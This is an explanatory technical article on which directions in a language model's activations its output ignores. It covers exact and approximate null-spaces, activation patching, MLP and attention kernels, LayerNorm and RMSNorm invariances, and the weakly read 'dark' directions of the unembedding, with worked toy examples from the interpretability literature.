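# Finding the parts of a language model's activations that its output ignores

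## What does it mean for a subspace of activations to be ignorable?

A language model turns text into vectors of numbers, called activations, and transforms them step by step to predict the next word. An ignorable subspace is a set of directions in which an activation can change with little or no effect on the model's output.

Finding an ignorable subspace reduces how much of a model's activations we have to explain. In Llama-2-7B, an activation between two layers has 4,096 numbers, but if the output responds to changes in only some directions, only those directions need explaining. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) starts from this idea and describes a method that removes superfluous directions from a network's activations, aiming for a "simpler but equivalent representation" of the network. The reduction could be large. According to *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), only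 a low-rank, context-dependent subspace affects a model's output, which means few directions at a time, and different ones for different inputs. How far we can rely on a claim like that depends on what "affects" means, which can be defined in several ways.

### Inside a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Most language models are transformers, which start by giving each position a vector that depends on the token there. The rest of the model reads and updates these vectors, and the running vector at each position is called the residual stream.

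A stack of layers follows, each with an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over the tokens so far and uses those weights to mix the information it copies from them. The MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. A simple choice for the nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each block adds its output to the residual stream without overwriting what is there, so whatever one block ignores passes on to the next. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore treats the residual stream as a bottleneck, since any effect of the input on the output has to pass through it at every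 layer, at one position or another.

Most transformers normalise the residual stream, rescaling the vector to a standard size, before each block processes it. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials.

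Interpretability work constantly compares two output distributions, one before some change to the model's insides and one after. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

where $t$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree and grows when $Q$ gives little probability to tokens that $P$ favoured. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For a sense of scale: if a model gives one of two answers a probability of 90%, and a change brings that down to 70%, the divergence is about 0.12 nats.

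### Changing part of an activation

An activation $h$ with $d$ numbers is a point in $d$-dimensional space. A direction is a unit vector $v$ in that space, and the product $v^\top h$ measures how far $h$ extends along it. A direction can combine all $d$ numbers, not just one. A subspace is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding some chosen directions. If the columns of a matrix $P$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, then $PP^\top h$ is the projection of $h$ onto it, meaning the part of $h$ that lies in the subspace. The remainder, $h-PP^\top h$, is perpendicular to the subspace.

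Researchers test whether a model uses a subspace by changing the activation there and running the rest of the computation. The simplest change is to add a vector. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses $h' = h+\alpha \hat w$, where $\hat w$ is the direction under study and $\alpha$ is the size of the change, with random directions as controls. Other researchers add the difference between the mean activations under two conditions to try to turn one condition into the other.

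Ablation removes the activation, or its part in the subspace, by replacing it with zero, the mean over many inputs, the value from another input, or a constant fitted for the purpose. The choice of replacement matters because the model may never produce zero at that place, whereas a mean is at least in the middle of the values it does produce.

Activation patching copies a value from one run into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with landmarks. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of some component. Then run it on "The Colosseum is in", with the stored activation in place of the component's own. If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. The same trick works for a subspace: keep the part of the activation outside it and swap only the part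 inside. With $h_b$ for the activation on the base input, which receives the patch, and $h_s$ for the activation on the source input, the patched activation is

$$h_b + PP^\top (h_s-h_b).$$

If the subspace is the entire space, patching it is whole-state patching. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses whole-state patching as the reference for every more sophisticated method because it requires no learning. Distributed alignment search (DAS), by contrast, trains $P$ until the patch has the desired effect.

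### Exact ignorability

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, supply the cleanest definition. Let $f$ stand for everything the model computes after the chosen place, and let $X$ be a set of activations. The behavioural null-space of $f$ with respect to $X$ is

$$\mathcal N(f,X)=\{\,v : f(x+v)=f(x)\ \text{for every } x\in X\,\}.$$

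When $f$ is multiplication by a single matrix $W$, the ignorable subspace is the kernel of $W$, the set of vectors $v$ with $Wv=0$, because then $W(x+v)=Wx+Wv=Wx$. The choice of $X$ makes no difference in this case, since the effect of adding $v$ is the same for every $x$. In a whole network, the effect usually depends on $x$, so the choice of $X$ matters a great deal.

Suppose first that $X$ is the whole space, so that the equation must hold for every vector that one could write down. Take two members $u$ and $v$. Then

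$$f(x+u+v)=f(x+u)=f(x).$$

The first step uses the fact that $v$ is harmless at $x+u$, and the second that $u$ is harmless at $x$. So the sum of two harmless changes is harmless, and the null-space is closed under addition. It may still not be a subspace, because a subspace must also contain every multiple of its members. For example, shifting $x$ by $2\pi$ leaves $\sin x$ unchanged, but shifting it by half as much flips the sign. For a subspace to be exactly ignorable, changes of any size along its directions must leave the output identical. Makelov and colleagues call such a subspace causally disconnected. The activation's projection onto it can be set to any value without changing the model's output.

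Now let $X$ be only the observed activations, as it is in every experiment. The first step of the proof then fails, because $x+u$ may not be in $X$. We don't know that $v$ is harmless outside $X$, so two changes that each pass the test may fail it together.

Two subspaces can each be ignorable even when the subspace they span together is not. Let $f(a,b)=ab$, and suppose that $a$ and $b$ are both zero on all the data. Changing either one alone leaves the output at zero, so each is exactly ignorable on this data. But changing both to 1 changes the output to 1. Testing a thousand directions one at a time and finding each harmless therefore doesn't show that the subspace they span is ignorable.

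### An example with four numbers

A model small enough to check by hand shows how the cases differ. Its activation has four numbers, and its output is

$$f(x)=x_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)+x_4.$$

On the data, $x_1$ and $x_3$ take many different values, $x_2$ ranges from $-3$ to $-1$, and $x_4$ is always 0. We start from the activation $(5,-2,7,0)$, for which the output is 5, and we use $(2,-1,3,0)$ as the source for patching. The table shows how much the output changes when we change one number and keep the others fixed.

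| Number changed | Set to 0 | Patched from the source | Raised by 0.5 | Raised by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | −5 | −3 | +0.5 | +3 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_4$ | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | +3 |

The output does not depend on $x_3$, so $x_3$ is exactly ignorable. It could still record the topic of the prompt without error. A classifier could then be trained to detect the topic from the activation, even though nothing downstream uses that information.

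In this data, $x_2$ is always $-1$ or below, and ReLU returns zero for anything that is not positive, so lowering $x_2$ or raising it by up to 1 never changes the output. Raising it by 1 twice, however, takes an activation that started at $-1$ to $+1$, which increases the output by 1. Closure therefore fails, because the null-space of the observed data contains the step of $+1$ but not twice that step.

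$x_4$ passes both removal and patching perfectly because its value is 0 on every input, which leaves nothing to remove or swap. Yet the output responds to $x_4$ exactly as strongly as it does to $x_1$. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction dormant. Their formal definition requires only that patching in values from real inputs almost never matters while some other value would matter substantially, so it also covers $x_2$. In their three-number toy network, however, the dormant unit stays at 0 on all the data, like $x_4$. The narrower sense is worth keeping because the two cases call for different precautions. Data can show that ordinary variation in $x_2$ has little effect on the output, but they can't show this for $x_4$ because it doesn't vary.

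The table changes one number at a time, so it misses another exactly ignorable direction. Raising $x_1$ and lowering $x_4$ by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. The exactly ignorable subspace therefore has two dimensions, one along $x_3$ and one along $(1,0,0,-1)$, although neither $x_1$ nor $x_4$ is ignorable by itself. Projecting out both dimensions turns $(5,-2,7,0)$ into $(2.5,-2,0,2.5)$. The output is still 5, but half of it now comes through $x_4$, which doesn't happen on any real input. An intervention that preserves the output can therefore change how the model produces it.

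### Approximate ignorability and what it has to specify

Trained networks rarely ignore anything as exactly as $x_3$. Even for a single matrix, *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) considers the strict null-space too brittle after training and uses an approximate one with a threshold instead. Approximate definitions are also normal for whole networks. A subspace is approximately ignorable if, for all inputs in a stated set and all changes of a stated kind and size within the subspace, the output moves by no more than a stated tolerance. A claim that a subspace is ignorable is therefore definite only if it specifies the site, the set of inputs, the output to compare, the kind and size of change, and the tolerance.

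The site is the layer and the token position, or several of them together. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on pairs of film reviews that differ in two words. Patching either word's position alone at an early layer moves the model's verdict about half as far as patching the whole layer does, because the output still depends on the other word. So a weak effect at one position can mean that the information is also present elsewhere.

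Whether a subspace is ignorable can depend on the inputs. Grant and colleagues use the term "dormant behavioural changes" for changes that seem to have no effect in one set of contexts but alter the output in others. They point out that ruling these out would require testing every possible context, which nobody can do. A claim that a subspace is ignorable therefore has to state which inputs it covers.

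Whether a subspace is ignorable depends more on which output one compares than on any other choice. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) examines which changes to the model's final state can alter the four answer logits on four-option questions. At most four dimensions can, out of between 2,047 and 4,095 depending on the model, and the paper counts the rest as null-space. The theorem is correct, but the number is so small mostly because the paper looks at only four tokens. Comparing the whole next-token distribution would involve tens of thousands of unembedding vectors instead of four. A test that only checks whether the most likely token stays the same is more lenient, since every probability can change as long as that token remains the most likely. And because attention carries information forward, a change at one position can leave the next token the same but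 alter a token ten places later.

Intermediate results are another output one might care about. Grant and colleagues stress that a change that is null for $f$ as a whole can still alter what happens halfway through $f$. Such a change undermines a claim about how a middle layer works, even though it doesn't affect a claim about the model's answers.

Whether the output ignores a change also depends on the change's size and sign. In the toy model, the output ignores a change of $+0.5$ to one number but not a change of $+3$. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) shows why sign matters. In a check on a small artificial model, the researchers pushed an activation along a direction that pointed the opposite way from the feature it matched. The measured effect was exactly 0.0, even though the direction mattered a good deal, because pushing that way drove the output into the range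 where ReLU returns zero.

An intervention may also have no effect because the method is faulty. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studied models that reason in writing before they answer, and planned a check in which steering should have changed the final answer. Steering changed none of the 400 answers, so the paper labels its steering results uninterpretable. This is right, because we can't learn anything from an intervention's failures if it also fails where it should succeed.

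The same work also describes a separate experiment that swapped activations without fixing a bound on the effect in advance. It notes that the result therefore cannot be used as evidence that the final answer is insensitive to the swapped state. Showing that a subspace is ignorable requires evidence that the effect is smaller than a stated bound, and the lack of a significant change does not establish that.

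Even a small tolerance for changes in the output can allow a change in the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured how much ablating sets of features changed the next-token distribution of a model answering true-or-false questions. Ablating random controls changed it by close to zero nats. Ablating the set that did affect the model's behaviour changed it by only 0.11 nats on average, which the paper describes as a localised shift. A researcher who had chosen a tolerance of 0.15 nats beforehand would have declared those features ignorable. A mean close to zero is also compatible with a large effect on a few inputs. Finally, two changes that are each within the tolerance can exceed it together, so an approximately ignorable subspace needs a test of joint changes even more than an exactly ignorable one does.

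### Several names and an older relative

No single paper founded the idea, and its vocabulary developed piecemeal. Besides "causally disconnected" and "behavioural null-space", the literature has "causally inert" directions and, in Grant and colleagues' account of DAS, a causally irrelevant "extra" subspace that contains any activity the hypothesised variables don't account for. These terms mean different things, as the toy model shows.

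Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, call a direction causally inert if swapping its value between inputs barely changes the output on average. By that test $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are all inert, while only $x_3$ is causally disconnected. For their main result, they fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums of an activation's numbers, to predict the birth years of 8,000 named people from inside Llama-2-7B. An ordinary least-squares probe predicted the years well. But when they swapped values along its direction from one person to another, the model's guess at the decade came no closer to the second person's. The squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Swapping along the direction of a probe fitted with a penalty on large weights reduced the error to 7.1.

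Emneby and colleagues attribute the failure to the fitting procedure, which puts heavy weight on directions in which the activations hardly vary. Their explanation is convincing, and it also limits what "inert" can mean here. Swapping natural values along such a direction changes the activations only slightly, so it would have little effect even if later layers depend strongly on that direction. This test therefore does not show whether the probe's direction is like $x_3$ or like $x_4$.

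Neuroscientists had a version of this concept years earlier. In *Cortical activity in the null space*, Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014) asked how a monkey's motor cortex can be busy preparing a movement while the arm stays still. They found that the changes in neural activity during preparation cancel out in the signals sent to the muscles, and they distinguished these "output-null" patterns from "output-potent" ones. According to the review *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024), output-null factors do not drive the muscles directly but are essential to the overall computation. Activity that has no net effect on the muscles during preparation can therefore still shape the movement that follows. The same could happen in a transformer, where the next attention block may read a mid-network direction that the unembedding would ignore.

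## Which directions are exactly ignorable because of how the model is built?

The shapes of a model's matrices and the formulas of its normalisation steps make some directions ignorable no matter what the model has learned. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, these directions span three quarters of the dimensions in each MLP's hidden layer but only one dimension in the residual stream. Many newer models normalise differently and have no such direction in the residual stream.

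### The MLP's hidden layer

An MLP's hidden layer is the output vector of its nonlinear function. In GPT-2 small it has 3,072 numbers. The model uses them only once, multiplying them by the block's second matrix, the down-projection $W_{out}$, to get the 768 numbers that the block adds to the residual stream. So every direction in the kernel of $W_{out}$ is exactly ignorable.

The shape of the matrix sets a minimum number of such directions. Each column of the down-projection is the vector that one hidden neuron writes into the residual stream (*From Detection to Refusal*, 2026). A layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 of these vectors in a 768-dimensional space, where at most 768 vectors can be linearly independent. So there are at least $3{,}072-768=2{,}304$ independent ways to change the neurons' activations together so that the changes in what they write cancel out. If the matrix has full rank,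 as Makelov and colleagues assume, the kernel has exactly 2,304 dimensions.

These directions are combinations of neurons, much as $(1,0,0,-1)$ combined two numbers in the toy model. A single neuron lies in the kernel only if its whole column is zero, so testing neurons one at a time would miss nearly all of this subspace.

Activations can vary a lot within the kernel. Makelov and colleagues compared sentences like "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with versions that start with the two names in the opposite order. In the hidden layer of layer 8, they found a kernel direction that separates the two kinds of sentence well. Patching along it changed the model's preference between the names by 0%, because a kernel direction can't affect anything downstream, even when it carries information about name order. This variation can still make a patching experiment misleading if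 the patched direction lies only partly in the kernel.

The guarantee holds after the nonlinear function but not before it. Some changes to the function's 3,072 inputs also leave the block's output the same, but they form a curved surface around each activation. The harmless directions therefore depend on the starting activation, and there is no fixed subspace to ignore.

### What one attention head reads

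An attention block has several heads that work in parallel, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small. Each head multiplies the residual stream by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value at every position. The dot products between a position's query and the keys at the positions it can attend to determine the attention weights, and the head uses these weights to average the values at those positions.

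Each of the three matrices turns 768 numbers into 64, so its kernel has at least 704 dimensions. Together they produce 192 numbers, which leaves at least 576 dimensions that the head ignores entirely. The matrix that carries the head's result back to the residual stream turns 64 numbers into 768. It may have no kernel, because only a matrix that reduces the number of dimensions is certain to have one.

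A direction that one head ignores may still affect other parts of the model. In the task with the two names, three heads in layers 9 and 10 are mainly responsible for copying the right name. Makelov and colleagues stacked these heads' query matrices, which gives a kernel of 576 dimensions, and took a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that encodes the order of the names. Patching along the whole direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 140.7%, so on average it preferred the wrong one. Patching along only the part in the kernel still reduced the preference by 13.9%. That change could not have affected the three heads' queries, except perhaps slightly through normalisation, so it must have affected the output through other parts of the model.

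### The residual stream as a whole

A direction of the residual stream is ignorable only if every later component that reads the stream ignores it, or if the effects happen to cancel. In GPT-2, the stream has 768 dimensions, and the attention heads of a single layer read $12\times3\times64=2{,}304$ numbers from it. Each of the twelve query matrices can remove up to 64 dimensions from the shared kernel, so the queries alone may remove all $12\times64=768$. The same layer's MLP then reads the stream through another 3,072 rows of weights.

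The count shows only that a shared kernel isn't guaranteed. A trained model could still have one if many of its matrices read the same directions. Makelov and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, no subspace after layer 8 lies in the kernel of all later components. The later heads' query matrices alone rule one out. This result covers one site in one small model, but the surplus of matrices reading the activations is at least as large at earlier layers, because more blocks follow them.

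Some activations are exactly ignorable because of the order of the tokens. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so changing the activations at one position can't affect the predictions at earlier ones. After the last attention block, no information moves between positions, so if we compare only the prediction that follows the final token, the entire residual stream at every earlier position is exactly ignorable from there on. This doesn't help us understand the vector at the final position, where the model makes that prediction.

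### Normalisation and softmax

The first exception at the predicting position itself comes from LayerNorm, the normalisation step in GPT-2. For a vector $x$ with $d$ numbers and mean $\bar x$, *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) gives the standard definition:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\bar x\mathbf 1}{s(x)}+\beta,\qquad s(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac1d\|x-\bar x\mathbf 1\|^2+\epsilon}.$$

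Here $\mathbf 1$ is the vector whose entries are all 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The model learns the scale parameters $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Adding a constant $c$ to every entry of $x$ also raises the mean by $c$, so $x-\bar x\mathbf 1$ stays the same, and $s(x)$ does too because it depends only on that difference. Therefore $\mathrm{LN}(x+c\mathbf 1)=\mathrm{LN}(x)$ for every $x$ and $c$.

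In GPT-2, the all-ones direction $\mathbf 1$ is exactly ignorable because every block reads the residual stream through a LayerNorm, and a final LayerNorm comes before the unembedding. Suppose we add $c\mathbf 1$ to the stream after some layer. The next block's normalised input is unchanged, so it adds the same output and the stream still differs by exactly $c\mathbf 1$. The same holds at every later block, and the final LayerNorm removes the difference. The argument fails if any block reads the stream directly, as in the original 2017 transformer, which normalises after each addition.

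Llama-2-7B and many other recent models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x}{\sqrt{\|x\|^2/d}}.$$

If no entry of $\gamma$ is zero, RMSNorm gives the same output for $x+v$ and $x$ only when $x+v$ is a positive multiple of $x$. This requires $v$ to be parallel to $x$, and no fixed nonzero $v$ is parallel to every $x$. RMSNorm therefore creates no ignorable direction in the residual stream.

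The length of the vector is a partial exception for both kinds of normalisation. Doubling the whole activation just before the final normalisation has almost no effect, and would have none without $\epsilon$. But this change is along the activation itself, so its direction differs between inputs. Doubling the activation earlier in the model does affect the output, because later blocks would add outputs of the old size to a vector twice as long.

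Softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, provides another exact invariance. Adding $c$ to every logit multiplies every exponential by $e^c$, and the factor cancels in the division:

$$\frac{e^{z_t+c}}{\sum_u e^{z_u+c}}=\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

The direction in logit space that raises every token's logit equally is exactly ignorable. It corresponds to a direction in the residual stream only if some vector there produces that equal increase, and with 768 dimensions and tens of thousands of tokens there is no reason to expect one. Directions that the unembedding scales down a lot are at best approximately ignorable.

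Attention also uses softmax to turn the dot products between a query $q$ and the keys into weights. Adding the same vector $u$ to the keys at all positions changes each of that query's dot products by $q^\top u$, which leaves the weights unchanged. Adding $u$ to only one key would usually change the weights.

### Why the kernel check did not find the LayerNorm direction

GPT-2 small uses LayerNorm, so $\mathbf 1$ is exactly ignorable after layer 8, where Makelov and colleagues report no shared kernel. Both results can hold because Makelov and colleagues computed the kernels of the query matrices alone, without LayerNorm. LayerNorm removes the constant before the query matrix is applied, but the matrix itself may still map $\mathbf 1$ to a nonzero vector.

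Their software complicates this explanation. They used TransformerLens, a library that can rewrite a model's weights while preserving its output, and its tutorial on this same task loads GPT-2 small with such rewriting switched on. According to the library's *further comments*, the software first multiplies LayerNorm's scale parameters into each matrix that reads from the stream. The vector that reaches the matrix then has a mean of zero, so the part of the matrix that responds to $\mathbf 1$ has no effect, and the software sets it to zero. After that step, every reading matrix maps $\mathbf 1$ to zero, and a check of their kernels should find exactly one shared direction, up to rounding.

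Makelov and colleagues don't say which options they used. They may have used matrices without this last step, which is optional in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, or they may have disregarded the one trivial direction. In either case, the right count for GPT-2 small is at least one, and one dimension out of 768 hardly affects their main point. But a kernel computed from a model's weights can depend on how the software prepared them.

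### Directions that nothing writes to

LayerNorm also creates a special direction in its output, and this one is not ignorable. Before LayerNorm applies $\gamma$ and $\beta$, the entries of the vector add up to zero. Undoing those two steps therefore gives

$$\sum_i \frac{\mathrm{LN}(x)_i-\beta_i}{\gamma_i}=0$$

for every input, as long as no $\gamma_i$ is zero. Write $\gamma^{-1}$ for the vector with entries $1/\gamma_i$. The output's extent along $\gamma^{-1}$ is then the same on every input, fixed by $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Riechers (2024) describes the same fact geometrically: all outputs of LayerNorm for vectors with $N$ numbers lie in a flat slice of $N-1$ dimensions.

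A four-number example shows the difference between the two directions. Let $\gamma=(1,2,4,4)$ and $\beta=0$, and leave out $\epsilon$. LayerNorm turns the input $(5,3,5,3)$ into $(1,-2,4,-4)$ and the input $(3,3,5,5)$ into $(-1,-2,4,4)$. Both outputs have zero dot product with $\gamma^{-1}=(1,\tfrac12,\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$. Adding 10 to every entry of the first input doesn't change its output, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean. But adding $\gamma^{-1}$ to the first output changes its first entry from 1 to 2, and the next matrix can respond to that change, even though LayerNorm never produces variation along $\gamma^{-1}$. The all-ones direction is like $x_3$ in the toy model with outputs $x_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)+x_4$, and $\gamma^{-1}$ is like $x_4$.

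Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, looked for this unoccupied direction in 14 trained models. They recorded activations after the final normalisation and computed the direction along which these varied least. In all nine LayerNorm models, the cosine between this direction and $\gamma^{-1}$ was at least 0.9999 in absolute value, where 1 is a perfect match. In the five RMSNorm models, all Qwen or Gemma, it was at most 0.10. Only two of the nine LayerNorm models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, process language; the others process images or video.

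Shirodkar and Narayanan treat the match as a test of their prediction, but the equation above guarantees it. A mismatch would mean that they had recorded the wrong activations or lost precision, and they also recommend the test for catching those errors. The test does guard against assuming that $\gamma^{-1}$ points roughly along $\mathbf 1$ in trained models, as it would if all the scale parameters were equal. In the image model ViT-B/16, the two are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.007, and the measured direction follows $\gamma^{-1}$.

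They also claim that training creates further directions that are about a thousand times "deeper" than this one. In the first block of Pythia-70M, they measured 2.40 along $\gamma^{-1}$ and about 0.002 along the direction with the lowest value. These numbers are averages of squares, without the mean subtracted. By their own theorem, the variance along $\gamma^{-1}$ is zero, the lowest possible, so the 2.40 presumably reflects the constant offset that $\beta$ produces. If so, the comparison shows that the learned bias is large along $\gamma^{-1}$, not that training has left less variance along other directions.

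Their results on Gemma 4 are more informative because these models use RMSNorm, so any unoccupied direction must come from training or the choice of inputs. On text alone, two Gemma 4 models had a residual-stream direction with unusually little variation. In the smaller one, E4B, adding images and audio raised the variance along that direction from 0.20 to 0.54. In the 31B model, a nearly unoccupied direction remained even with images. Neither measurement involved changing an activation and observing the output, so we don't know whether later layers would respond to a change along these directions.

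### Dead directions in the weights

In these papers, a "dead direction" is formally a direction in weight space along which the Fisher information is zero. Fisher information measures how strongly the model's output distribution responds to small changes in the weights. A weight direction can be dead even when the corresponding activation direction is not ignorable. Suppose a layer multiplies an activation $h$ by a matrix $W$. Adding $g a^\top$ to the weights changes the result by $g\,(a^\top h)$, which is zero if the activations have no component along $a$. But adding $a$ to the activation changes the result by $Wa$, which may be large.

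The toy model contains both cases. Its weight on $x_4$ is 1, and we could raise it to 100 without changing any output on the data, because $x_4$ is always 0 there. That weight is dead, but changing $x_4$ would still change the output. The weight on $x_3$ is zero, which makes $x_3$ exactly ignorable, but raising that weight would change the output because $x_3$ varies. So evidence that a weight direction is dead isn't enough to justify ignoring an activation direction.

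Changing the next weight matrix along the LayerNorm direction, $\gamma^{-1}$, can still have an effect. If $\beta$ gives LayerNorm's output a constant nonzero component along that direction, the change adds the same vector on every input, as changing a bias would. *Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) found this in DINOv2, an image model, after fine-tuning. The activations' component along $\gamma^{-1}$ had a nonzero mean and a standard deviation of about $8\times10^{-16}$, which is zero up to rounding. The Fisher information there was 10,000 to 50,000 times smaller than along an ordinary direction, but not zero.

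Most of that paper's other results also concern weights, but one type of dead structure also matters for activations. When a hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have both shrunk to zero, its column in the down-projection is zero, so the neuron is exactly ignorable by itself. Shirodkar searched all twelve blocks of the fine-tuned DINOv2 model and found no such neuron. The weakest neuron in each block had weights at 44% to 73% of the block's median size.

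Another exact symmetry of the weights leaves no fixed subspace of the activations to ignore. Applying the same rotation $R$ to all of a head's queries and keys preserves their dot products, since $(Rq)^\top(Rk)=q^\top k$, so rotating the query and key matrices this way doesn't change the attention weights. But the rotation moves each query by a different amount in a different direction, and it preserves the dot products only if the keys rotate as well.

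## Is the part that the vocabulary hardly reads ignorable?

The unembedding scales down some directions of the residual stream so much that they barely move the logits directly. Experiments since 2024 show that models still use these directions, mostly through routes that bypass the unembedding, so a small direct effect on the logits isn't enough to make a direction approximately ignorable.

### How the unembedding ranks directions

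The singular value decomposition writes the unembedding matrix $W$ as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,a_i v_i^\top .$$

The $v_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the residual stream, and the $a_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors with one entry for each vocabulary token. The singular values $\sigma_i$ are zero or positive, sorted from largest to smallest. If we move the normalised activation one unit along $v_i$, the logits move by $\sigma_i a_i$, which has length $\sigma_i$. So $\sigma_i$ measures the size of the direct effect of $v_i$ on the logits, and $v_i$ lies in the kernel if $\sigma_i=0$.

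In GPT-2 small, the unembedding turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, so its shape doesn't force it to have a kernel. But Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that its singular values drop sharply, to nearly zero, around index 755. About a dozen directions form a near-kernel. One is probably the all-ones direction, which LayerNorm removes anyway, but the others come from training. Dropout, which randomly zeroes some of a model's activations during training, seems to encourage them. When Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in dropout, the version trained with it had lower singular values, especially among the smallest ten or so.

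*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) studied the Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It calls the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values "dark", by analogy with dark matter. In the 13B model these are 256 of 5,120 directions. The dark space is a looser idea than GPT-2's near-kernel, because the unembedding still reads it weakly.

Some MLP blocks in these models can write mostly into the dark space, possibly because their output is useless and the model has learned to put it where it does no harm. To test this, Cancedda removed parts of the spectrum from the output of one MLP at a time, or from the residual stream after one layer, and measured the loss on 405 English prompts. The loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

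In the 13B model, filtering the MLPs in layers 0 and 3 did far more damage than filtering any other. For layer 3, the loss stayed high until the filter let the last 5% of the spectrum through. Cancedda also removed only the part of the residual stream that was dark for both the unembedding and the embedding, the matrix that supplies each token's starting vector. Up to about layer 20 or 25 of 40, this did more harm than removing random directions. So the dark space contains output that the model uses.

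### Small logit changes between likely tokens

The ranking should be most reliable at the final activation, where only the last normalisation, the unembedding and softmax remain. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) tested it there in ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models. For each of 1,024 documents, Xu replaced the dark part of the final activation with its average over other documents, and compared the effect with that of changes of the same length in random subspaces. Xu kept the normalisation scale fixed, so the changes could act only through the unembedding. In every model, the dark changes moved the logits less than the random ones. But on average they changed both the predicted distribution, measured by KL divergence, and the loss several times as much.

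Xu illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "She poured the milk into the", after which "cup" and "glass" are both likely. Suppose the activation has two numbers, and the unembedding has the rows $(3,1)$ for "cup", $(3,-1)$ for "glass" and $(-3,0)$ for each of two unlikely tokens. The unembedding's singular directions are then the two coordinate axes, with singular values of 6 and about 1.4.

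The activation $(1,0.5)$ gives "cup" a probability of 73%. Lowering the first number by 0.5 moves the logits by a total distance of 3, but the probability of "cup" only falls to 70%. Lowering the second number by 0.5 instead moves the logits by only 0.7, yet "cup" and "glass" become equally likely.

A singular value counts every token equally, and almost all of a vocabulary is implausible at any given point in a text. For small changes, the KL divergence is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability:

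$$D(P\,\|\,Q)\approx\tfrac12\sum_t P(t)\Big(\delta_t-\sum_u P(u)\,\delta_u\Big)^2,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the change in the logit of token $t$. Only differences between likely tokens contribute much to this sum, and Xu found that the dark directions carry a large share of the difference between the two most likely ones.

The effect is uneven. The dark changes altered the prediction more than the random ones did in only 47% to 68% of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss. The effect also matters for compression. Xu found that cutting the smallest singular directions out of the unembedding changed the logits less than cutting random ones did, but increased the loss more.

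### How a longer vector lowers confidence

A direction can affect the prediction even if the unembedding maps it exactly to zero, because the final normalisation divides by the length of the whole vector. Suppose the final activation has length 3 and is perpendicular to the unembedding's kernel, and a neuron adds a vector of length 4 that lies in the kernel. The activation's length rises from 3 to $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. After RMSNorm, the original component is $3/5$ as large as it would have been without the neuron's contribution, and so is every logit.

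If the top token led its only rival by 2 before, it now leads by 1.2. Its probability falls from

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+1}\approx0.88\qquad\text{to}\qquad\frac{e^{1.2}}{e^{1.2}+1}\approx0.77.$$

The top token stays the same, but the model is less confident in it. With LayerNorm the calculation is almost the same, except that the learned bias $\beta$ adds a fixed amount to each logit, and this amount doesn't shrink.

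The unread part makes up 80% of the vector's length in the example, which is realistic. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) measured the dark part at 77% of the length in the final layer of Qwen3-8B and 58% in that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In real models this part also contributes directly to the logits, accounting for 11% of the logits' total length in Qwen and 25% in Llama.

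The effect of a change along such a direction depends on how long the vector's part in that direction already is. Adding a part of length 0.3 instead of 4 would lengthen the vector from 3 to only 3.015 and shrink the logits by 0.5%. But if the unread part already has length 4, lengthening it by 1 cuts the lead from 1.2 to about 1.03.

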